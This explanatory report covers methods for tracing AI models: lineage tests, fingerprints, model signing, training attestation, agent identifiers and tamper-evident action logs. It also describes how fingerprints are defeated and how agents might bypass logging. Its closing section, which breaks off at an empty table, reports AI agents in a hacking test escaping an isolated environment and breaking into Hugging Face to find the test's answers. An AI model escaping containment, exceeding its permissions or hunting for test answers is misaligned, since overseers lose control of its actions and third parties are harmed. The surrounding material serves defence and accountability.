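Even a perfect catalogue of Hugging Face would cover only part of the models in use. CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body, reports that Alibaba's Qwen models have more than 300,000 derivatives, of which 151,448 are on Hugging Face. Some of the rest are presumably on other hubs, such as Alibaba's ModelScope. Different definitions may also explain part of the gap. In March, Hugging Face counted 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or more than 200,000 including every model with a Qwen tag.

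Hosted models are missing altogether, including the versions providers customise for businesses. The summer report warned that its data exclude hosted use and private deployments.

The catalogue also doesn't show what happens after a download. If a company downloads a model once, trains it on its own records and copies the result to a thousand machines, the hub counts one download. Another company's test software may download the same model a thousand times without anyone using it. So no one can use the count of three million repositories to work out how many models or agents are running.

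The criminal in the earlier example would have had no reason to upload the altered copy, so investigators could search all of Hugging Face for its hash and find nothing.

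## Tests that identify a model from its weights or its answers

A hash identifies only exact copies, so it cannot link a model to a compressed or slightly altered version that behaves almost the same. Someone can even rearrange much of the file without changing the model's answers, because the order of the units within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two units, along with their connections, leaves the model's calculations unchanged.

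Lineage tests look for statistical resemblance instead. Each test starts with a null hypothesis, usually that two models are unrelated, and produces a p-value, the probability of a resemblance at least as strong as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. A tester who reports every pair with a p-value below 0.01 will wrongly report about 1% of unrelated pairs as related (the false-positive rate).

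### Comparing weights

Training a new model starts from random weights. Fine-tuning starts from an existing model's weights, which still carry traces of that model's random start. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses these traces to test the null hypothesis that two models started from independent random weights.

Their first test compares hidden units, the small calculations that a layer runs side by side. Each unit has its own row of weights. The test has four steps:

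1. Take the same layer from both models and measure how similar each unit in one is to each unit in the other.
2. Pair the units one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Calculate how well the positions of the paired units agree, using Spearman's rank correlation.
4. Convert the correlation to a p-value, and combine the p-values from all the layers.

If a layer has *h* units and the two members of pair *i* are *d*ᵢ places apart, the correlation is

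*r* = 1 − 6(*d*₁² + … + *d*ₕ²) / (*h*(*h*² − 1)).

If one model descends from the other, unit 5 in the first usually pairs with unit 5 in the second, so the differences are small and *r* is close to 1. Independent models have no common order, so the pairing is random and *r* is close to 0. In a layer of four units where only the third and fourth were swapped, *r* would be 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Four units are too few to show descent, but real layers have thousands, where even a correlation of 0.1 would be almost impossible by chance.

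These p-values are exact if every order of the units is equally likely before training and training does not favour a unit because of its position. Ordinary training meets both assumptions. Zhu and colleagues could therefore prove the false-positive rate instead of estimating it from examples, and that rate holds even if both models learned from the same data.

The test compared 21 models with the design of Meta's Llama 7B, which make 210 pairs, and found all 69 related pairs. For the related pairs in the paper's main results, the p-value was below 10⁻³⁰⁷, too small for ordinary computer arithmetic. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens (words or word fragments), more than a third of the number used in Llama 2's original training. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, shares an ancestor with Llama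 2 70B.

Shuffling the units after training would defeat this test, so Zhu and colleagues built a second one. In many models, each layer has two sets of weights that must stay in the same order for the model to work. The second test pairs one model's units with the other's twice, once using each set, and checks whether the two pairings agree. Shuffling changes both pairings in the same way, so it doesn't affect the result. The test can also compare models of different sizes, and it showed which layers of Llama 3.1 8B were the ones that Meta had reused in two smaller models. Its p-values are not exact, but those for the 141 unrelated pairs of models were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be.

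Neither test shows the direction of copying. A positive result could mean that one model was derived from the other, or that both were derived from a third.

Cheaper tests now make larger comparisons practical. *Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) describes each layer by how it relates the tokens that both models' vocabularies contain, so it can compare models of different sizes and designs. It measures a distance from 0, for models that are the same in every respect the test measures, to about 1.571, for models with nothing in common. On a set of 117 models, with the threshold set so that 1% of unrelated pairs would be wrongly flagged as related, Spanner found 94% of 83 parent–child pairs. Comparing 1,000 models of 8 billion weights each takes about 17 hours and $30 of computing, not counting downloads. An earlier test called AWM, which did slightly better on its own benchmark, would take 86 days and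 $3,704.

Ritch also checked 101 parents that uploaders had declared on Hugging Face. Two of the models had no detectable connection with the stated parent, and several others were closer to a different model.

### Comparing answers

Investigators often cannot get a suspect model's weights because the model runs on somebody else's server. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, use only the model's answers. They send the same unfinished texts as prompts to the suspect, the possible parent and a set of unrelated "control" models, and record the next token each model predicts. The test statistic is the share of prompts on which the suspect and the possible parent predict the same token.

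Some agreement is normal because all these models have learned the same languages, and the controls show how much to expect. For each control, the null hypothesis is that the suspect agrees with the possible parent no more often than with that control. The researchers report a relationship only if they reject this hypothesis for every control, using stricter thresholds to account for the number of comparisons.

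Suppose the suspect agrees with the possible parent on 40% of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 30%. The standard test for comparing two proportions gives

*z* = (0.40 − 0.30) / √(2 × 0.35 × 0.65 / 3,000) ≈ 8.1,

so the gap is about eight times the variation that chance alone would typically produce.

Nikolić and colleagues tried this on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, none with more than 4 billion weights. With 3,000 prompts, the test found 80–90% of the true relationships, and 90–95% of the relationships it reported were real. With more prompts, the test found more relationships but reported more false ones. On the benchmark of smaller models, going from 500 prompts to 2,000 raised the share of true relationships found from 56% to 77% but lowered the share of reported relationships that were real from 95% to 92%.

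Using more prompts can make this test less reliable, because its null hypothesis is about similarity, which can have causes other than ancestry. With enough prompts, the test detects the slight resemblance between two models that learned from similar texts. Poorly chosen controls also produce false reports of ancestry. With only four random controls, barely half of the reports were correct on one benchmark and fewer than a tenth on the other.

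When other researchers later tried the test in *Witness Overlap* (2026), it found 146 of 160 related pairs and wrongly flagged one of 2,400 unrelated ones. Other answer-based methods vary widely in accuracy. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) compared several on models related and unrelated to Mistral 7B. A method called TRAP flagged 65% of the relatives that had gone through further training, but also 57% of the unrelated models. Another, LLMmap, wrongly flagged 4% of unrelated models in that trial and 27% in a trial with compressed models. The paper's own method did best, wrongly flagging at most about 1% of unrelated models, but its inventors also designed the comparison.

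*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) confirms that independent models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its derivative. Its solution uses the order of a model's training examples. Models memorize recent examples slightly better than earlier ones, and models derived from them keep this pattern. The null hypothesis is that the suspect model has no connection with the developer's training run. The test statistic is the correlation between each example's position in that run and the probability that the suspect model assigns to its text.

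Because developers shuffle their training data at random, these p-values are exact too. Across more than 40 fine-tuned models, all but six were at most about one in 100 million. The test also indicated that a widely used research model, pythia-2.8b-deduped, was trained on a different dataset than its documentation states. But the test requires knowing the training order, which few developers publish, and the main trials used between 100,000 and 5 million tokens of queries per model.

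### Checking a hosted model

A customer of a hosted service may simply want to know whether the provider runs the model it advertises, because a provider can save money by compressing the model or substituting a cheaper one. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test whose null hypothesis is that the service's answers have the same probability distribution as the genuine model's.

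The auditor collects several answers to each prompt from both sources. The software compares answers two at a time and counts the positions where they have the same token. It then calculates

average agreement within the genuine answers + average agreement within the service's answers − 2 × average agreement between the two groups.

This is a form of the maximum mean discrepancy. If both groups come from the same model, the three averages differ only by chance, so the result is close to zero. Suppose that two genuine answers agree on 20 positions on average, two of the service's answers on 24, and one of each on 15. The result is then 20 + 24 − 2 × 15 = 14. To check whether 14 is unusually high, the auditor can randomly reshuffle the answers between the two groups many times and count how often the result is at least 14.

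With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test typically detected compression or watermarking 77% of the time at a 5% false-positive rate. Gao and colleagues then checked 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published, far more than would be expected by chance at the 1% threshold. Some differed from the genuine model as much as another model would. Each audit cost less than $1. Liang had co-founded one of the nine companies, Together AI, whose services all passed. Gao and colleagues disclosed this and said that none of the companies saw the results before publication.

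A provider may fail the test because it compressed the model or changed a setting for ordinary reasons, so failure does not prove fraud. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) points out that a dishonest provider may also pass, because the test covers only the questions the auditor asked. The paper audited unofficial resellers and found that answers one reseller sold as coming from GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed detectably from those of OpenAI's own service.

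*Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) reports that long conversations also make models harder to identify. A reseller can send the first few messages to the genuine model and the rest to a cheaper one, which saved 52–61% of the cost in Tian's experiments. The cheaper model then imitates the style of the earlier replies. When Claude Haiku was passed off as the more expensive Claude Sonnet, a program that recognises models by their writing detected it 87% of the time if Haiku had written all the replies, but only 54% of the time after such a switch. Long conversations can also make a test reject an honest service. When Tian compared replies from long conversations with reference answers from new ones, Gao and colleagues' test rejected each of the nine genuine models at least 55% of the time.

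Tian's remedy is to send the same conversation to the official model. For each audited message, the auditor collects four official replies and ranks the reseller's reply among them by how closely it resembles the genuine model's writing. If the reseller is honest, every rank is equally likely. Over four messages, the test wrongly flagged 5.6% of honest sessions and caught 81% of substitutions, at a cost of about $0.45 for Sonnet. The test requires access to an official version of the model.

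### Fingerprints planted in advance

A developer can make a model easier to recognise by training it, before release, to give a particular odd answer to a secret prompt. The developer can later send that prompt to any suspected copy. An unrelated model would be very unlikely to give the same answer.

Early fingerprints of this kind were fragile. *KinGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning erased one older type and that merging with another model quickly removed two older types. KinGuard's own fingerprint, which tests for a body of knowledge instead of a fixed phrase, survived nearly every merge. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) had similar success with a statistical pattern in the model's wording, and most of the fingerprints in *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) also survived fine-tuning. However, each paper tested its own fingerprint, mainly against the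 kinds of alterations its authors expected.

Developers can also give each recipient a copy with different fingerprints, so that they can trace a leaked copy to whoever leaked it. Recipients might compare their copies and suppress any answer that differs. To prevent this, *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the copies overlapping sets of fingerprints. If each copy had about 500 fingerprints from a pool of 2,048, the developer could almost always identify three recipients who worked together. This suits a model shared privately with a few companies, but not weights that anyone can download, because every user gets the same file.

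The developer must plant a fingerprint before the model spreads, so the method cannot trace models already in circulation. The developer must also keep the prompts secret, and outsiders may have to take the developer's word for the result.

### Heavy alteration and disguise

Ritch compared Spanner with PhyloLM, a test that uses only a model's answers, on models altered in various ways. The table gives typical distances from the original model. The two tests use different scales, so the distances in each column can be interpreted only by comparison with that column's figures for unrelated models.

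| Relationship | Distance by weights | Distance by answers |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed to 8 bits per weight | 0.020 | 0.044 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.141 | 0.249 |
| Merged, compared with each parent | 0.146 | 0.219 |
| Compressed to 3 bits per weight | 0.528 | 0.851 |
| Narrowed by removing part of each layer | 1.056 | 2.843 |
| Long further training on general text | 1.441 | 0.430 |
| Cut down, then trained on a larger model's output | 1.565 | 0.441 |
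| Distilled, compared with the model it imitates | 1.568 | 0.987 |
| Unrelated, from the same laboratory | 1.568 | 0.779 |
| Unrelated, from different laboratories | 1.568 | 1.159 |

Fine-tuning, merging and light compression leave the evidence in a model's weights and answers largely intact. Long further training changes the weights much more than the answers, and narrowing a model does the opposite, so an investigator with access to the weights should test both. A few rows in the table are based on only one to four pairs.

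Spanner barely detected the link between Llama 3.1 8B and a model that Meta had cut down from it and then retrained on the output of larger models. But Zhu and colleagues' second test had matched individual layers of the same two models. Comparing models part by part can evidently find a connection that an overall distance misses.

Weight tests cannot detect pure distillation. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent because it has its own random start. Tests that compare answers do little better. In Ritch's data, the answers of a distilled model and the model it imitated typically differed more than those of two unrelated models from the same laboratory.

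A watermark in the original model's answers can help identify models trained on them. The provider's software uses a secret key to guide the random choice between possible next words, and a model trained on enough of the resulting text picks up a faint trace of the key. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a suspect model's answers contain any information about the key. The test measures how closely the answers resemble text produced with the real key and with each of 999 decoy keys, then ranks the real key among the decoys.

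They trained 1,200 small models on watermarked answers to math problems for each watermark setting. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, their method detected 79% of these models in the easiest setting and 45% in the hardest. In the hardest setting, it did no better than chance if at most a tenth of the training text carried the watermark. Further training on other text also greatly weakened the signal. The method works only if the provider watermarks its text, which Anthropic has done for Claude models released since August 2026, according to Chang and colleagues.

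Most of these results assume that nobody is trying to evade detection. Nikolić and colleagues leave deliberate evasion for later work, Ritch did not test it, and *Stemma* (2026), a newer answer-based test, explicitly excludes it. The limited evidence suggests that a determined owner has the advantage. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) completely defeated ten recent fingerprinting schemes while keeping the models useful. Tian found that a reseller who knew the auditor's scoring method could cut detection from 90% to 78%.

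Zhu and colleagues' second test was more robust. They retrained each of a model's 32 main blocks from scratch, one at a time, and the test still detected the model's ancestry in every case. In Kuditipudi and colleagues' trials, the three models with the weakest evidence of descent had also become much worse at predicting text. Hiding a model's origin may therefore reduce its quality, though Nasery and colleagues' results show that it doesn't have to. When an owner has a motive to hide a model's origin, a match is still good evidence of descent, but the absence of a match is little evidence that the model is unrelated.

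### Searching a whole hub

A test that works well for checking one suspect model can produce too many false positives to be useful for a search. Suppose investigators want to find all 500 descendants of a dangerous model among three million unrelated models on Hugging Face. A test that detects 95% of descendants would find 475 of them. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it would also flag 30,000 unrelated models, so only one in 64 flagged models would be a descendant.

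| False-positive rate | Unrelated models flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30,000 | 1.6% |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 14% |
| 0.01% | 300 | 61% |
| 0.001% | 30 | 94% |
| 1 in 3 million | 1 | 99.8% |

A search of the whole hub would therefore need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000. To establish that rate with 95% confidence by counting mistakes, researchers would need about 300,000 independent comparisons of unrelated models without a single error, and none of the trials described here made nearly that many. *Witness Overlap* reports one mistake in 2,400. That rate would produce about 1,250 false flags across the hub, but with so little data the true number could plausibly be 6,000.

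Exact p-values avoid this problem. With Zhu and colleagues' first test, investigators could set the threshold at one in a billion and still detect related models, whose p-values are below 10⁻³⁰⁷. But the test compares only models of the same design, and shuffling a model's units defeats it.

Investigators can also narrow the search to models labelled for text generation. Ritch counted 441,895 of these among the 3.27 million models on Hugging Face on 23 November 2026. A test with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly flag only about 4,400 of them, and a stricter test could then check each one. At Ritch's prices, the first pass would cost around $13,000, excluding downloads, if every model had 8 billion weights. Two tests that each have a 1% false-positive rate would both wrongly flag the same model only 0.01% of the time if their errors were independent. But if both tests rely on answers,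 the same similarities in training data might mislead both.

Mapping the ancestry of the entire hub would be far harder. Three million models form 4.5 trillion pairs, so even a test that wrongly linked only one pair in three million would produce 1.5 million false links.

The altered model on the criminal's rented server is much easier to identify. The investigators have its weights and might need to compare them with only 50 well-known originals. At a 1% false-positive rate, that would produce an average of 0.5 false matches, and a second test could probably rule out any that appeared. The investigators could then say with some confidence that the model came from GLM-5.3, but they would still not know who had altered it.

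## Trials of signed models and of identity for running systems

Lineage tests reconstruct a model's origin after the fact and give a probability. If the developer signs the files before publishing them, users can check definitively whether they have exactly the files the developer released, which is a narrower question. Several companies now sign their models. Engineers have also built systems that record a training run, identify the software on a server or keep a history of an agent's actions. Many of these are still prototypes, and they differ in who does the checking and what happens to a system without identification.

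### Signing a model with Sigstore

Signing software used to mean guarding a private key for years. Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, lets developers use a key that exists for a few minutes and a login they already have. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, adapted it for AI models. Signing takes five steps:

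1. The developer logs in with a provider such as Google or Microsoft, which returns a token confirming the account. An automated training system can have an account of its own.
2. The signing software generates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore's certificate authority. The authority returns a certificate linking the key to the account, where a web certificate would link it to a website name. The certificate typically expires after ten minutes.
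3. The software hashes the model's files.
4. It signs the hashes with the private key.
5. It sends the signature and the certificate to Sigstore's public transparency log, which returns a Merkle inclusion proof. The software no longer needs the private key and can delete it.

The developer then publishes the signature, certificate and proof in a small file next to the model. A user's software hashes the downloaded files, checks them against the signature, and confirms that the certificate names the expected account and that the log contains the entry. It can do this offline. By then the certificate has expired, but the log entry shows that the developer signed while it was valid. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates the check on one of IBM's Granite models. The check succeeds on the signed files and fails after one configuration file is deleted.

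The log is meant to expose misuse of the developer's account. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, a rogue employee who signs a model in the company's name leaves a public entry that the company can find. As on the web, the misuse is caught only if somebody reads the log.

Because of the ten-minute limit, Sigstore rarely has to revoke a certificate. In late 2026 the security company Chainguard found a flaw that let anyone with one stolen login token keep signing after the limit. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* reports that Sigstore's maintainers fixed the flaw on 22 November, the day they learned of it. The design also gives developers no simple way to take back a signature. If a developer discovers a year after signing a model that it is dangerous, the signature will still pass the check, so the developer has to warn users some other way.

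### What signing costs

Hashing a large model takes far longer than signing it. Meiklejohn and colleagues timed both on a server with 128 virtual processors and 240 gigabytes of memory.

| Model | Size of all files | Time to hash and sign |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 14 GB | 1.4 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30 GB | 1.5 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 263 GB | 2 minutes 48 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2,276 GB | 32 minutes 21 seconds |

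Signing took less than a second in every case. The time jumps between the 8B and 70B models because the larger one does not fit in the server's memory, so disk speed becomes the limit. Hashing a single one-terabyte file took about 13 minutes, which added 19% to the 69 minutes it had taken to save the file.

Verifying a signature took only about 6 milliseconds, but that excludes hashing the download, which takes the user roughly as long as it took the developer. At the speed measured for Llama 3.1 405B, hashing a 2.8-terabyte copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro would take about 40 minutes. That delay is acceptable once per download, but a company that starts new copies of a model all day would probably not want to repeat the full check each time.

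### Which attacks a signature stops

Meiklejohn and colleagues were mainly concerned with two attacks, in which an intruder uploads a malicious version of a model to the developer's account or the hub itself replaces the files. The first is realistic, since researchers had found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face accounts. If the developer normally signs its models, the replacement will fail the signature check unless the attacker also controls the login used for signing. The log also makes it harder to target one victim with a special version, because the victim can check that the version they received is publicly recorded.

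Impersonation is harder to stop, because an impostor can open an account with a name resembling IBM's and use it to sign a malicious model. The signature will be valid for that account, so the check protects only users who know which account to expect. IBM publishes the address used to sign its earlier Granite models, and users have to type it into the command that checks the signature.

A signature also can't protect against an attack that happens before signing. Ultralytics, a software company known for its image-recognition models, was attacked this way in December 2024. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) recounts that the first malicious releases came from the company's own automated release system and carried valid signed statements of their origin. The attackers uploaded later releases with a leaked access token, and these had no such statements. The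 signatures did not stop the attack, but they helped investigators work out which releases had come by which route.

Google (2025) claims that signing lets users trust a model, provided nobody has compromised the training system. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, fired an intern in 2024 for interfering with a training run. If the company had signed the resulting model, the signature would still have been valid. Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge that users cannot learn from a signature alone what a model does or how its developer produced it.

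Signatures also do not carry over to derivative models, because the files have new hashes. Whoever compresses a model can sign the new version, but that signature identifies only them. Someone who removes a model's safeguards can publish the result unsigned, and it will run just as well.

### Who signs and who checks

Hugging Face has long let uploaders sign their changes with their own keys, but hardly anyone does. Meiklejohn and colleagues, citing earlier studies, put the share of signed models at under 2%. One of those studies, *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024), gives a much lower figure. Uploaders signed 1,240 of 2.02 million changes to about 100,000 models in 2023, and Hugging Face marked only 296 of those signatures as valid.

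Schorlemmer and colleagues compared Hugging Face with three sites that distribute ordinary software.

| Site | Policy on signing | Signed in 2023 | Valid signatures among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central (Java) | Required | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub (packaged applications) | Optional, with a dedicated tool | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI (Python) | Optional until May 2023, then withdrawn | 0.2% | 48.4% |
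| Hugging Face | Optional | 0.1% | 23.9% |

Signing was common only on the site that required it. News of major attacks, including the 2020 break-in at the software company SolarWinds, had no measurable effect on signing at any of the four sites. The last column shows that about a quarter of the signatures on Maven Central failed the check, nearly always because the public key had expired, was missing or was otherwise unusable. Docker Hub's tool managed the keys for its users and produced no invalid signatures. Sigstore should also avoid most of these failures, because it leaves developers with no long-term key to lose.

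In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, tried to make signing models easier. It announced a free tool in April (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*), and a common file format followed. In this format, a single signature covers a list of hashes for all the files in a model (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). This prevents an attacker from combining genuine files from different versions, which would be possible if each file were signed separately. Developers can use the format with Sigstore, a certificate from another authority or a bare key.

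Some large developers have adopted it or something close to it:

- Cohere, a Canadian AI company, signs all its Command models on Hugging Face, according to Cohere's *Securing AI supply chains* (2025).
- IBM signs its Granite models but still calls the feature experimental in IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security*. Users check models up to version 4.2 through Sigstore, and models from version 5.0 against a certificate that leads back to DigiCert. The newer check does not involve Sigstore's public log.
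- NVIDIA signs every model in its own catalogue, including its packaged versions of other companies' models. For its copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, the signature shows that NVIDIA published these files, and users have to take NVIDIA's word that they came from Meta.

Users mostly have to check signatures themselves. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* lists the commands to type. NVIDIA's software for running models automatically compares checksums, which reveal a damaged download, but it does not check the signature. The instructions also have users download the certificate from the same NVIDIA service as the model, so an intruder who took over that service might be able to replace both. It is unclear how many users run any of these checks.

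Engineers have tried two ways of sparing users this work. In one, an experiment with Google's model hub Kaggle, the hub signed each model during upload under the uploader's account, checked the signature and displayed the result. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) says users would no longer have to guess whether a model came from Meta or from a spoofed account. For that, the hub would have to establish who is behind an account called "Meta" by checking documents rather than through cryptography.

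Automatic signing would raise the number of signed models, as it has raised the number of signed code changes on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. Shittu, Sadik and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Commit Signing on Github*, followed 71,694 developers there. About 89% appeared to have signed changes, but GitHub had produced most of those signatures, for changes people made in a web browser. Fewer than 6% of developers had ever signed anything themselves, and 42% of those had stopped signing while still contributing code. A signature that a hub adds for its users shows only that the upload came from someone with access to the account. Nesbitt makes the same point about registries that sign everything they receive, where an upload made with a stolen token gets the same signature as a genuine one.

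The other approach checks the model where it runs. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes an add-on for Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing software across many servers. Before a program starts, the add-on checks the signature of the program's model and blocks the program if the check fails. This lets a company enforce signature checks on its own servers, but only for programs that its staff have labelled for checking. Programs without the label start even if their models are unsigned. Sigstore described the add-on as an early, experimental version.

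### Recording the training run

A signed record of training could supply some of what a signature on the finished files leaves out. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, present a prototype from the chipmaker Intel that relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that keeps a program's memory private even from whoever operates the machine. It works in four stages:

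1. Software inside the protected environment hashes everything that goes into the training run, including the data, the starting model and the settings.
2. It monitors the run and hashes the model that comes out.
3. It signs a record of all this with a key generated by the hardware, together with an attestation of the software that was running.
4. It adds the record to a public log built on Sigstore's.

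Each record also contains the hashes of the records for its inputs. If one company trains a model and another fine-tunes it, a third party can follow the records back from the fine-tuned version to the original data. This would replace the unverified parent field on a model card with evidence, provided every company in the chain used Atlas or a compatible system.

In preliminary tests, Atlas slowed the fine-tuning of two fairly small systems by less than 8%. One of them was based on BERT, a language model from 2018. Developers train today's leading models on thousands of graphics processors, and Spoczynski and colleagues say attestation for such chips was still a weak point. They also exclude physical attacks on the hardware, which matters because the companies Atlas is meant to check include the cloud providers that own the machines.

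*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026), from Ghent University, needs no special hardware. It uses a training platform as an independent observer. Developers submit their data, starting model and settings, and the platform runs the training itself. It then hashes everything and signs a bill of materials, which anyone with the platform's public key can check. Producing the record took about 0.4 seconds, whether the training had lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes.

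In exchange, developers can use only pre-approved types of training, because they could falsify the record if they could run their own programs on the platform. So far these types cover simple classification and prediction tasks using tables or images, which are much simpler than training a language model. The platform also does not check whether the data is safe to train on. If a developer submits a dataset containing examples planted to make the model misbehave, AIBoMGen will still accurately record its hash and sign the result.

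Users of Atlas have to trust the hardware, and users of AIBoMGen have to trust the platform's operator. In both cases, a model trained elsewhere has no record, and people decide for themselves whether to use it.

### Why mathematical proofs of training do not yet scale

In principle, a developer could prove that a given training procedure and dataset produced a given set of weights, without asking anyone to trust a machine or an observer. One method is to give an inspector the training data, the code and copies of the model saved during training. The inspector can then check the developer's claim by repeating parts of the training. But this reveals the full dataset, which most large developers keep secret.

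Zero-knowledge proofs avoid that by letting someone prove that a calculation was correct without revealing its inputs. Researchers have produced such proofs for simple statistical models and some neural networks. Meiklejohn and colleagues found in 2025 that every existing method needed either very large proofs or very long computing times, and that none had been shown to work for large models at a reasonable cost. The proof must cover every step of the calculation, so if proving a step took a thousand times as long as performing it, a three-month training run would take 250 years to prove on the same hardware.

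Meiklejohn and colleagues therefore make a more modest proposal, in which a developer would publish a short cryptographic commitment to a list of its training data. If a novelist later asked whether a certain book was on the list, the developer could prove whether it was without revealing the other entries. This could help settle copyright disputes, but the commitment doesn't prove that the developer trained the model on that list and nothing else.

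### Servers that identify their software

Users of a hosted model never see its files, so a signature on those files is little help to them. Hardware attestation instead provides evidence about the server. As the server starts, a protected part of its hardware hashes the software being loaded and signs the hashes with a key that the chip's maker vouches for. The user's device can check the signature, but it also needs to know which hashes to accept. Otherwise an operator could run a different version of the software for people it wanted to spy on.

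Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, addresses this with a public log. It handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone's own processor. Apple's published design works as follows:

1. Apple adds the hash of each release of its server software to an append-only log, and publishes the software so that outsiders can inspect it.
2. Each server has an encryption key, and its security hardware signs an attestation covering both the key and the hashes of the software it is running.
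3. The iPhone checks the attestation and confirms that the log lists those hashes.
4. The iPhone encrypts the request so that only servers that have passed the check can read it.

The phone does all this automatically. A server that lacks a valid attestation, or runs software missing from the log, receives no data it can read. This is much stricter than any treatment of unsigned models, and Apple can impose it because it controls both the phones and the servers.

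The phone checks only which software is running, so researchers still have to read that software to find out whether it handles requests properly. Users also depend on Apple for the phone, the chips, the server software and the log.

The hardware may also be a weakness. Vandendriessche and colleagues chose not to rely on trusted execution environments, partly because researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from Intel's versions, for example by observing a chip's behaviour from outside.

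A developer can also use attestation to check a customer's server. A bank may want to run a model on its own machines to protect its data, while the developer wants to keep the weights secret. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* describes the Weight Custody Manifest, a proposed standard that sets the conditions a server must meet before it can use the weights. If the attestation shows that somebody has changed the approved software, the server does not get access. The standard is at an early stage. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that its public demonstration used made-up attestations and no real chips. The standard also could not help with open-weight models, since their weights are already public.

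### Identifiers for agents

An attested server may run thousands of agents for different customers. When one of them visits a website, the site usually receives only an internet address and a line of text naming the visiting software, which any other program can copy. An agent identifier would be a signed statement that is much harder to fake. It would have to name the organisation running the agent and distinguish that agent from the organisation's others to be useful after an incident. A random number could replace the customer's name if the organisation kept a private record of which customer it belonged to.

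The most developed version of this idea is Web Bot Auth, a draft standard for signing the requests that automated programs send to websites. OpenAI began using it for ChatGPT's agent in 2025. Suppose an agent run by the imaginary company agents.example wants to buy something from shop.example:

1. The company publishes its public key at a standard address on its own website.
2. When the agent sends a request, the company's software signs the name of the shop, the current time and an expiry time, and adds a pointer to the public key.
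3. The shop fetches the key and checks the signature.

A copied signature would not work at another shop, because it covers the name shop.example, and it would soon expire. If the check succeeds, the shop knows that the request came from agents.example and whom to contact if the agent causes trouble. The shop does not learn which model the agent uses or who sent the agent, unless the company adds that information.

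The website checks the signatures itself or pays a security company such as Cloudflare to do it. The site also decides whether to accept unsigned requests, slow them down, make the visitor solve a puzzle or refuse them. Refusing them all would shut out human customers, whose browsers do not sign requests either. An agent that operates an ordinary browser on someone's own computer can therefore look much like a person. Signing lets honest companies get their agents recognised and admitted, but it doesn't reveal which unsigned visitors are agents.

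### Records of what agents did

A signed request shows which company's agent contacted a website, but not what else the agent did. The provider of a hosted agent can keep a history of its actions, but customers have to trust the provider's record. An agent running on someone's own computer may leave only ordinary system logs. These seldom show what the agent was trying to do, and a program with enough access can alter them.

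*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) presents PunkGo, a program that sits between the agent and the computer to keep a better record. When the agent tries to change a file, for example, PunkGo checks whether the owner has permitted the change and whether the agent has used up its allowance of actions. If the owner has marked the action as risky, PunkGo waits for a person to approve it. It then adds an entry to a Merkle tree stating who did what, to what and when.

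The system is fast enough for everyday use. It typically delays each action by less than 1.3 milliseconds and can handle about 400 actions a second. When the log has 10,000 entries, the proof that it contains a particular action is 448 bytes. Zhang tested the system and found no way for an agent to exceed its permissions or rewrite its history through PunkGo.

Some of the record still depends on what the agent's side reports. When an agent runs another program, PunkGo logs the hash of the result that was submitted to it rather than computing the hash itself. If an agent could reach the computer without going through PunkGo, those actions would not be logged.

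The computer's owner is a bigger problem, because anyone with full administrative control can stop PunkGo, edit the stored entries and build a new tree from them. Zhang explicitly excludes this case from the system's guarantees. The record is therefore good evidence for owners who want to know what their agent did, but not for a bank or a court that suspects the owner. Zhang proposes running PunkGo inside a trusted execution environment and regularly sending the root of the tree to outsiders, who would notice if it later changed. The version Zhang tested included neither measure, and an owner with something to hide could choose not to install PunkGo.

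## What incidents and takedowns show about tracing and withdrawing models

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, with some of their safeguards turned down, in an environment meant to be isolated. The agents got out and went looking for the test's answers on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face staff could see what the attackers had done but not whose agents they were. The two companies didn't work that out until 20 July.

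### How two companies traced one attack

The dates in this table come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and from Hugging Face's own publications.

| July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
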